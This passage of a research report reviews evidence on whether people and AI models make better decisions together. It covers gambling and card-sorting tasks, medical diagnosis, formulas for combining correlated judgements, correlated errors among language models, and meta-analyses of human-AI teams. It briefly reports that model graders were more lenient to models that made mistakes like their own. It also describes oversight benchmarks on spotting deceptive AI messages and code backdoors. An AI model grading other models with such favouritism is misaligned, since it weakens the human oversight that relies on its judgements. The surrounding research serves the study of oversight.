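| Cambridge Gambling Task | Sees ten red and blue boxes, guesses which colour hides a coin, and bets part of the score; 64 rounds | Three models beat people, GPT-4o matched them, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse | Models changed their bets much less as the odds changed |
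| Wisconsin Card Sorting Task | Matches cards by an unstated rule, which changes without warning after eight correct answers in a row; 64 rounds | Four models beat people, DeepSeek-R1 matched them | Most models' mistakes came from keeping to the old rule, while people's were more often random |

These tasks isolate the conditions under which intuition is supposed to help, and people mostly did worse than the models. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so people would be unlikely to do better against today's. The results do support the idea that people and models decide differently.

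On the Cambridge task, which method is better depends on the goal. Li and colleagues compare players with a strategy of always betting the maximum, 95% of the current score, on the more common colour. If a player bets a fraction $f$ of the score and wins with probability $p$, each round multiplies the score on average by

$$1 + f(2p-1)$$

which is highest when $f$ is as large as possible. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, a 95% bet raises the expected score by 19%. But one win and one loss would leave the player with less than a tenth of the starting score, because $1.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0975$. A player who wants the score to grow steadily over many rounds should instead maximise

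$$p\log(1+f) + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

The correct bet is $f = 2p-1$, where $p$ is the chance of winning, so it is 20% when that chance is 60% and 80% when it is 90%. People bet around 25% at the weakest odds, fairly close to the correct amount, and bet more as the odds improved. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds.

Those two models had the highest total scores, but someone betting their own savings could reasonably prefer the human pattern. The disagreement is about how bad a large loss is. Agrawal and colleagues would call this a question of judgement, and a user could settle it by telling the model what to aim for.

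Li and colleagues suggest that people keep an advantage where success requires departing from strict rationality. Their example is the Wright brothers, whose test flights often failed. This isn't very convincing, because a failed flight still teaches the pilot something, so risking several crashes can be rational for someone who cares enough about eventually flying. The example is also selective, since people who took similar risks and never succeeded are less famous.

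### Responding to new facts

If people use context better than models do, they should be better at adjusting a judgement to the details of a case. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, summarises a 2025 experiment on this. Models gave much the same answer each time they saw the same scenario, while people varied widely. But when the researchers made small changes to the scenario, the models' answers often shifted more than people's did. The models overreacted to context, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that they miss it. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o's behaviour stayed much the same when they reworded the task or gave it a medical setting, so the oversensitivity probably depends on which details change.

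Medical schools measure this skill with script concordance tests. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes the format. Each question briefly describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact, and the test-taker rates how much the fact should change their view. For example, the patient has chest pain, the possible diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new fact is that the patient took a long flight yesterday.

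The marks depend on how many members of an expert panel chose the same rating. Suppose six of ten experts think the flight makes a clot slightly more likely and three think it makes one much more likely. Under the usual scoring, "slightly more likely" earns full marks and "much more likely" earns half.

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues built a benchmark for language models from script concordance tests, which score answers by how well they agree with a panel of doctors. The best models did about as well as medical students but not as well as senior doctors. Those models are now well over a year old, and the scoring would make the result hard to interpret even if they were new. If the panel gives too much weight to a symptom, a model that weighs it correctly loses marks. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) acknowledge in *Script Concordance Tests* that examiners infer good use of the information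 from high agreement. Comparing answers with what patients turned out to have would be a better test of who uses context well.

### Facts the model does not have

A doctor may see that a patient is grey and sweating, or hear from a colleague that the patient tends to play down pain. Facts like these are private information if the model never receives them. They can make a person's opinion useful even when that person is less accurate than the model.

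Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a simple example in which an outcome $Y$ depends on two facts and some random noise:

$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon$$

The algorithm sees only $X$. The expert sees both $X$ and $U$ but notices only whether each is positive or negative, so the algorithm can be much more accurate overall. The expert's opinion still contains information about $U$ that no algorithm could work out from $X$, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal it.

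Alur and colleagues therefore test for private information directly. If doctors know nothing relevant beyond the recorded facts, then among patients with the same recorded facts, the doctors' decisions should be unrelated to what happens next. The test goes as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Score the doctors' real decisions against what happened to the patients.
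3. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the two decisions. Score the new set of decisions, and repeat this step many times.
4. Count how often the swapped decisions score better than the real ones, settling ties at random. If this is rare, the doctors probably knew something that the recorded facts did not contain.

Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor admits the first and sends the second home. The first then has a serious bleed and the second recovers. Swapping the decisions would have made both wrong. One such pair means little, since choosing at random which patient to admit would be right half the time. But if the decisions and outcomes both differed in ten pairs, and doctors admitted the right patient in all ten, the probability of that happening by chance would be only 1 in 1,024.

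In practice, few patients match exactly. If a pair consists of an 80-year-old and a 70-year-old, the doctor may simply have taken account of age, which the algorithm also knows. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly finding private information is at most

$$\alpha + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon^*)^L\right] + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen threshold, $L$ is the number of pairs and $K$ is the number of swapped sets. For the worst-matched pair, $\varepsilon^*$ measures how far the two ways of assigning the decisions are from being equally likely. It is zero for perfect matches, and the middle term then disappears. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the extra pairs are usually worse matches.

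One study examined doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients who came to the emergency department of a large academic hospital system with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. It compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score that uses nine facts, such as whether the patient has liver disease. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the study found strong evidence that their decisions contained information the score lacked.

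A follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about the data, which cover 3,617 patients. A random 80% of them fell into 669 groups, within which patients had identical values for all nine facts. Most groups had only a handful of patients, which was enough to suggest that doctors add something on average, but not to show which patients most need a doctor's opinion. At most levels of the score, the doctors' decisions helped to predict which patients with that score would come to harm. This included the levels just above and below the recommended threshold for admission, where an extra opinion is most likely to change the decision.

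To find out where doctors help, the follow-up puts patients in larger groups that no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully divide. A group $S$ qualifies if every such algorithm $f$ satisfies

$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

which means that within the group, the algorithm's predictions have almost no connection with the outcomes. For decision trees with at most three questions in a row, more than 5,000 combinations of facts reduce to seven groups. A hospital could then ask for a doctor's opinion only in the groups where it adds something.

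The follow-up acknowledges that the emergency-department result may be flawed, because a doctor's decision can affect which outcomes are recorded. If nurses record a second bleed in an admitted patient but nobody records one in a patient at home, admission will seem to predict harm even if the doctors knew nothing extra.

A bigger limit for the argument about language models is that the result compares doctors' knowledge with only nine facts. We would expect doctors to know more than that, but the result doesn't show that they know more than a model that has read the patient's full history, the nurses' notes and a transcript of the conversation.

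### Passing private information to the model

Private information gives people an advantage over a model only until someone passes it on to the model. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score already uses some facts that staff record when a patient arrives, so it relies partly on human observation. A hospital could go much further and give a model audio of the consultation, video of the patient and readings from bedside monitors. The model could also question the patient directly, although clinical trials would have to test how well models take a medical history.

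However, access to information helps a model only if it interprets the information correctly. A model that overlooks open panels on a plane may also miss that a patient is holding one side of their abdomen. For now, models' poor visual perception means that only people can use some of the information a camera records. Other information is harder to record, such as what a doctor feels when pressing on the abdomen, or what a patient will tell only a doctor they trust. Recording everything would also cost money and intrude on patients' privacy, so hospitals may choose not to record some information even when they could.

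Even where the gaps remain, they are a reason to ask people what they know rather than to let them decide. A nurse can report that the patient looks grey, and the model can weigh this along with everything else. This works less well for things people notice but can't put into words. A doctor who feels that something is wrong without knowing why can report only the feeling. But a model could still use that feeling as an input by learning from past cases how often such feelings were right.

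### Information that people have but do not use

People also overlook relevant facts that are right in front of them. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a small language model to find facts in a text that could improve on an existing recommendation. In one of their tasks, a vision model estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient's heart is working badly, and the doctor also has a radiologist's written report. The language model has to pick out the findings in the report that would improve the decision, leaving out any that merely repeat what the estimate already reflects. The value of a set of findings $S$, given a recommendation $Z$, is

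$$V = E[\text{best payoff knowing } S \text{ and } Z] - E[\text{best payoff knowing } Z]$$

During training, the model earned a reward in proportion to this improvement, and only for findings that were actually in the text.

The researchers then recruited 232 people to judge whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and the verdict of one group of raters, and the correct answer was the majority view of all the raters. With no other help, people got 49.8% right, about chance. With the model's findings they got 60.9%. With a direct prediction from another trained model they got 48.2%, even though the prediction contained the most useful information for the task.

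People could already read the conversations behind the findings, so the gain can't have come from new facts. The model picked out the relevant context that people had missed, which reverses the usual division of labour.

Models miss things too. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, was 76.6% accurate at predicting from scientific papers and their reviews whether the papers had been accepted. Its accuracy rose to 78.9% when it was also given findings drawn from those same reviews. A stronger model might notice these findings unaided and gain less. In the heart task, two doctors reviewed the findings for six patients and thought most of the findings made sense, but one doctor noticed a history of heart problems that the model had missed.

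## When different errors make a combined judgement better

The third premise is that people and models make mistakes on different cases. The table below shows the earlier example, in which the person is right in 70 of 100 cases and the model in 85.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 25 | 5 |

The opportunity is the 10% of cases in which the person is right and the model is wrong. The risk is the 25% in which the model is right and the person is wrong. An oracle combination, a hypothetical method that picks the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it, would get 95 of the 100 cases right, ten more than the model alone.

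That gain of ten is the same as the opportunity, and this is no coincidence. Let $B$ be the share of cases both judges get right, $O$ the opportunity and $R$ the risk. The person's accuracy is $B+O$, the model's is $B+R$ and the oracle's is $B+O+R$. The oracle's gain over the better single judge is therefore

$$(B+O+R) - (B+\max(O,R)) = \min(O,R)$$

When the model is the better judge, choosing between its answer and a person's can improve on the model only in cases where the model is wrong and the person is right. Discussion can go beyond this limit by producing an answer that neither gave. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI system that finds no cancer. Both are wrong, but by comparing their reasons they might reach the right diagnosis, a benign tumour. This is less likely on a yes-or-no question, because two judges who are both wrong have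 given the same answer, so no disagreement prompts them to look again.

Real choosers fall short of the oracle. Suppose a chooser sides with the person in a share $h$ of the opportunity cases and a share $f$ of the risk cases. Compared with always using the model's answer, it gains $hO$ and loses $fR$, so it comes out ahead only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{R}{O}$$

In the example, the chooser has to be more than two and a half times as likely to side with the person when the person is right as when the person is wrong. A chooser given only the two answers cannot do this. Its best policy is to follow the model whenever the answers differ, which makes the person's answer useless.

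### Judgements as noisy signals

A chooser can do better if it also knows how sure each judge is. Suppose a doctor and a model look at scans, half of which show a tumour. Each forms an impression of how suspicious a scan looks, which we can treat as a number:

$$x_i = d_i\,t + e_i$$

Here $t$ is $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ if there is a tumour and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ if there isn't. The noise $e_i$ follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The sensitivity $d_i$ is the difference between judge $i$'s average impression of scans with a tumour and of scans without one. Judge 1 is the stronger judge, so $d_1 \ge d_2$. The noise correlation $r$ measures how strongly the two judges' noise tends to go in the same direction on the same scan. A judge working alone reports a tumour when the impression is above zero, and is right with probability $\Phi(d_i/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a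 standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

To find the best way of combining the impressions, we can separate out what the weaker judge adds:

1. Subtract $r$ times the stronger judge's impression from the weaker judge's, which gives $y = x_2 - r x_1$.
2. The noise in $y$ is $e_2 - r e_1$. Its covariance with $e_1$ is $r - r = 0$, so it has no connection with the stronger judge's noise. Its variance is $1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$.
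3. The average gap in $y$ between scans with and without a tumour is $d_2 - r d_1$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the noise gives a sensitivity of $q = (d_2 - r d_1)/\sqrt{1-r^2}$.
4. Rescale $y$ so that its noise has standard deviation one, and add it to $x_1$ with weights $w_2$ and $w_1$. The sum has sensitivity $(w_1 d_1 + w_2 q)/\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$. This is largest when the weights are proportional to $d_1$ and $q$, and it then equals $\sqrt{d_1^2 + q^2}$.

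The best combination therefore has a sensitivity $D$ given by

$$D^2 = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - r d_1)^2}{1-r^2}$$

If $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = 1$, the stronger judge working alone is right 84.1% of the time and the weaker one 69.1%.

| Noise correlation $r$ | Squared sensitivity $D^2$ | Accuracy of the best combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 6.04 | 89.0% |
| 0 | 5.00 | 86.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.38 | 85.2% |
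| 0.4 | 4.05 | 84.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 84.1% |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 86.8% |

With these sensitivities, even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit. At $r = 0.5$ the gain is zero, because the weaker judge's impression is then a noisier copy of the stronger judge's. In general, the gain is zero when $r = d_2/d_1$, so it disappears at a lower correlation when the model is stronger.

The gain returns at higher correlations because the best combination then subtracts the weaker judge's impression, using it to estimate the noise that the two share. If a smudge on the scan raises both the doctor's and the model's estimates of the chance of a tumour, the doctor's estimate helps to show how much the smudge raised the model's. A hospital using this method would have to know the correlation accurately and be willing to count a doctor's suspicion as evidence against a tumour, so I don't expect many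 to try it.

### Choosing a partner

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derived an equivalent formula and tested their model on 4,800 distorted photographs. They asked 145 people to sort the photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks did the same task. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

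For two equally good judges of sensitivity $d$, the formula simplifies to $D^2 = 2d^2/(1+r)$. If each is right 84.1% of the time alone, together they are right 86.1% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.7, and 88.4% when the correlation is 0.4. An equally good partner of a different kind therefore helps more than one of the same kind if its errors are less correlated with the first judge's.

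This advantage disappears if the partner is much less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues required a person and a machine together to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, a stricter standard than beating the better single judge. This happened only within a fairly narrow band of differences in accuracy. Their fitted correlations were 0.33 between a person and a machine and 0.71 between two machines. With these values, the formula implies that a person needs at least 72% of the machine's sensitivity to be a better partner than a second, equally good machine. If the machine is right 84% of the time on a yes-or-no task, the person would have to be right about 76% of the time.

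The networks in this experiment are much older than today's language models, and they classified photographs that the researchers had made hard to see. The formula also applies to other judges, but the correlation may not be 0.4 for them.

### When nobody knows how good the model is

The formula gives the best combination when both sensitivities and the correlation are already known, which they aren't for a new model or an unfamiliar kind of question. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study when a person can still be certain of benefiting from the combination. Although the title refers to complementarity, they compare the combination with the person alone, which this report calls augmentation.

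They assume that the person can easily compare the model's answers with their own but doesn't know how closely the model's answers follow the truth. For example, a scientist can ask a model to predict the results of a thousand experiments, but would have to run them to find out whether the predictions were right. The scientist can find the part of the model's prediction that their own doesn't account for, as in the derivation above, and move their estimate slightly in that direction. This is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error if the model's answers rise with the truth by at least some known amount and the errors are not positively correlated.

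If the errors might be positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when

$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the truth and $\phi_H$ is the person's estimate. $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's answer and the truth, and $\gamma$ is the largest plausible covariance between the model's errors and the person's. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If that share is a third and $\delta$ is 0.6, then $\gamma$ has to be below 0.2 for the person to safely use the model's advice. The more errors they share, the better the model or the worse the person has to be to meet this condition.

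Byun and Wilder then compared forecasts by people with forecasts by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. The correlation between people's errors and the models' errors was 0.216 for the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 for ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. Byun and Wilder also tried instructions meant to make the model think differently from people, but only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task turned a positive correlation negative. In that combination, they told the model to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments, and the correlation fell to −0.338. This version of the model was the least accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.0351 instead of 0.0285, but combining its forecasts with people's gave the best result, slightly better than without the instruction.

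The ForecastBench result is harder to interpret because both the people and the model forecast poorly. People had a mean squared error of 0.514 and the model 0.451, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would have given 0.25. These errors may therefore not show how human and model errors usually relate.

### Whether language models share their errors

Error correlation is the degree to which two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. If language models' errors are highly correlated, a second model is a poor check on the first, which leaves more errors that a person could catch.

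*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

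Chance is an easy baseline to exceed, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students taking the same exam would probably also tend to choose the same ones. The leaderboards had no human test-takers to compare with.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom one model underrates can't rely on another to rank them correctly.

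Comparisons of this kind need to allow for accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of questions, whether or not their errors are related. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which both judges are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. In the 100-case table, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 65% and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 64%, so $\kappa$ is 0.03. The imaginary person's and model's errors are almost unrelated, but a perfect chooser would still gain only ten points.

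In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. They also had nine models mark other models' answers, and the markers were more generous to models that made mistakes like their own. All these models are now old, and the trend may or may not have continued in newer ones.

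The evidence from forecasting is similar but less reliable. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and describes them as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who forecast a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin will both have an error of −0.5 when it lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. The ForecastBench correlation may be too high for the same reason. The sensitivity formula avoids this problem because its $r$ compares the judges' noise after removing the effect of the true answer.

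None of these results shows that people's errors differ from models' errors, and Spiro found some evidence that they are similar. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic on much the same topics as the models. The comparison covered only five topics, so the evidence is weak, but we would expect this overlap if models had learned human mistakes from human writing.

### Neuroscientists and language models

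Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined the answers of people and language models on a test called BrainBench. Each question shows two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary, one real and one with altered results, and the task is to pick the real one. The study compared 503 answers from 171 neuroscientists, who also rated their confidence, with answers from three sizes of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. A model's answer was the version whose text it predicted better, and its confidence was how much better it predicted that version than the other.

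To combine the answers, Yáñez and colleagues calculated the probability that the first version is the real one:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_I + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M)}}$$

The size of $x_H$ is the person's confidence, and its sign shows which version they chose. $x_M$ does the same for the model. The weights $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$ come from other questions with known answers, and $\beta_I$ corrects for any general lean towards one side. In an invented example, the model's weight is 2, the person's is 1 and $\beta_I$ is zero. The person chooses the first version with confidence 0.9, and the model chooses the second with confidence 0.3. The total is $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, which gives the first version a probability of 57%, so the combined judgement favours the person's choice even though the model has twice the weight.

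The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a person improved every team of models. Adding a person to a model also helped more than adding another model. When the researchers ignored confidence and used only the choices, adding a person no longer reliably helped. This fits the argument from the 100-case table that a chooser needs a way to tell opportunity from risk. Confidence can provide it if both judges are well calibrated, meaning they tend to be more accurate when they are more confident.

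This was a favourable test for people. The researchers chose questions on which the gap between people and models was small, and left out the models that did best on BrainBench, because people might have nothing to add to the judgement of a much better model. They expect the benefit of combining judgements to shrink as models improve.

### Doctors and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind in medicine. It used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, along with 40,762 of the doctors' answers. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each ranked the five most likely diagnoses.

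A computer program combined the lists. It first matched different names for the same disease, then gave each diagnosis a score of one divided by its position on the list, multiplied by a weight for how accurate its source had been on other cases. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a model lists the clot first and doesn't mention pneumonia. With equal weights, the clot's scores add up to 1.5 and pneumonia scores 1, so the clot ranks first.

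Adding one doctor improved every model's results, although most models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time.

For the best model, the opportunity calculated from the published percentages is about 10% of all cases and the risk is about 25%, the same as in the 100-case table. The doctors and the model both missed the correct diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% we would expect if their misses were unrelated, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone. Their errors were therefore correlated, but correlated errors can still differ enough for a combination to help.

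It also helps that diagnosis is open-ended. The terminology that Zöller and colleagues used lists more than 83,000 disorders, so two judges who both miss the right diagnosis will often name different wrong ones. Agreement on a disease is therefore good evidence for it. The language models shared wrong diagnoses with one another more often than with doctors, so agreement between a doctor and a model is better evidence than agreement between two models.

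Editors chose the cases partly for their educational value, which may have left out very common and very rare problems. The researchers therefore regard the improvement as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The models date from early 2024 or before, and current ones should miss fewer diagnoses, which could shrink the improvement. The doctors and models also read the same text, so the doctors had no information the models lacked.

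### Pooling answers and giving advice

In both studies, people answered without seeing the model's answer, and a formula combined the two. Hospitals and firms usually show a person the model's answer and let the person decide. The person then has to judge both the case and the model's advice. If they see the advice before forming their own impression of the case, it may also influence that impression, and their answer then adds less independent information.

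Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared AI advice with a simple way of pooling human and AI answers. A person and an AI system answer separately, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as spotting skin cancer and fake videos, pooling was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice. Some of the AI systems were simple statistical models, not language models.

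People were reluctant to change their minds. When they first disagreed with the AI system and it was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI system was wrong, people who saw its advice did better. They correctly kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI system often mislead people too. Pooling did better overall because the AI systems were right 77% of the time.

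Pooling judgements can be more accurate than giving a person advice without achieving complementarity. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a model 85%, with unrelated errors. At the rates Berger and colleagues observed, giving the person the model's advice would produce about 77% accuracy, and pooling their judgements about 83%. Both are better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. If a second person could settle 80% of the disagreements correctly, pooling would be about 88% accurate, which is a reason to save the best experts for disagreements.

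Pooling also takes more human work, since a second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers calculated the results by pairing answers that people had already given. In practice, a second person who knows that a colleague and a machine have disagreed might take more care, or might try to guess which of them gave which answer.

AI advice can make people's errors less alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that people who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors than people without it, and gained more from a majority vote. One explanation is that good advice removes the mistakes nearly everyone would have made and leaves those particular to each person. Without AI help, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majority votes 70.5%. The votes would have reached 75.6% if people's errors had been unrelated, so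 groups of people also lose part of the benefit of pooling their judgements because they share mistakes.

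## How people and models perform when they decide together

When a person decides after seeing an AI system's answer, the result is on average worse than the better of the two would have achieved alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this by combining 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. The experiments provided 370 comparisons of a human-AI team with a person alone and an AI system alone. The paper expressed each difference in standard deviations so that different kinds of score could be combined.

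Most of these AI systems sorted or scored things and did not write text, so the results largely predate today's language models. The results may also have been changing over time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set.

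| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better single judge | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons with the better single judge | 370 | 171 |

Both analyses found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone, but didn't outperform whichever of the two did better alone. The margins of error for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so the figures don't show that generative AI widened this shortfall, but it doesn't seem to have eliminated it either.

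AI agents did almost all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the figures. A model from a different company rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. A bigger weakness is that only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI system alone, so the rest could show augmentation but not complementarity.

### When teams do better

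Results vary widely around the averages, depending most on whether the person or the AI system is the better judge alone. In the 2024 analysis, teams beat the better single judge by 0.46 standard deviations when that judge was the person, and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI system. Part of this difference follows from the definitions. When the person is the better judge, the team only has to beat the person, so any augmentation counts as complementarity.

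Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust an AI system. They illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI system 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the AI system was again right 73% of the time. Together they were right 69% of the time, less often than the AI system alone.

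Team performance also depends on the type of task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the person or the model working alone. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, teams scored 0.19 above. The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could easily be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Creative tasks often include both a part that needs an idea and a routine part, so there is more work to divide.

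Dividing the work also looks promising for other tasks. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of a task. The division may not have caused this, because those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments in which the researchers had fixed the division in advance.

### Two experiments with recent models

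Two experiments measured opportunity and risk directly, so they can show where teams lose their potential gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took 1,886 questions from nine sources covering knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and deception. More than 420 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI systems. One set is about whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse, and another is about whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive. Their 416 crowdworkers gave 35,613 answers, and the main model for comparison was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

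| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, by majority or most common answer | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Model alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Opportunity | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Risk | About 28% | 15.5% |
| Oracle combination | About 78% | 78.0% |

The risk and the oracle figure for Xu and colleagues are derived from the other numbers. In both experiments, a perfect chooser would have scored around ten points higher than the model.

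Xu and colleagues tested several routing rules, which decide case by case whether to take the person's answer or the model's, and found almost no gain over using the model alone. They fitted the rules to 40% of the questions and tested them on 952 others, after dropping one source on which the model was nearly perfect. The best rules got 69.3% right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference of about four questions that is far too small to distinguish from luck.

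Their test was hard for routing because they had chosen questions on which models tend to beat lay people. With a risk of 28% and an opportunity of 8.9%, a chooser has to be more than three times as likely to side with people when they are right as when they are wrong to improve on the model alone. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a ratio of just over 1.2 would have been enough. Across 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and partner, routing did on average 0.3 points worse than the better single judge, even though the researchers gave each combination the rule that turned out to work best. Some rules helped a little. On the questions kept back for testing, taking whichever answer had the higher confidence raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 79.1%.

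People were still more useful partners than a second model. The correlation between a person's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. (These correlations are between being right or wrong, so they aren't values of $r$ in the earlier sensitivity formula.) People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight tests, despite being less accurate overall.

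The size of the opportunity depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. Shi and colleagues wanted tests that left room for both judges to contribute, so they required a screening model to score below 70%. They rejected a test on spotting backdoors in computer code because the model scored 95.8%, which would have limited the opportunity to 4.2%. Crowdworkers may also be poor stand-ins for specialists, who would probably correct more mistakes in their own field.

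### What help did to people's answers

Both teams also tested whether a model could help people before they answered. Xu and colleagues focused on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about, because a hospital or firm would be most likely to pass those to a person. In one arrangement, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

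About two-thirds of that gain came from questions the model had got right, where help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points. On questions the model had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People were mostly adopting correct suggestions rather than catching mistakes, and adopting correct suggestions adds little if the model's answer is available anyway.

Shi and colleagues report more worrying results. One form of help showed the person three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without the model's confidence. Another split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers the model was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

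| | Without help | With help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's accuracy on Sonnet's mistakes (three possible answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| People's accuracy on Gemini's mistakes (smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| People's overall accuracy (three possible answers) | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| People's overall accuracy (smaller questions) | 62.5% | 64.5% |

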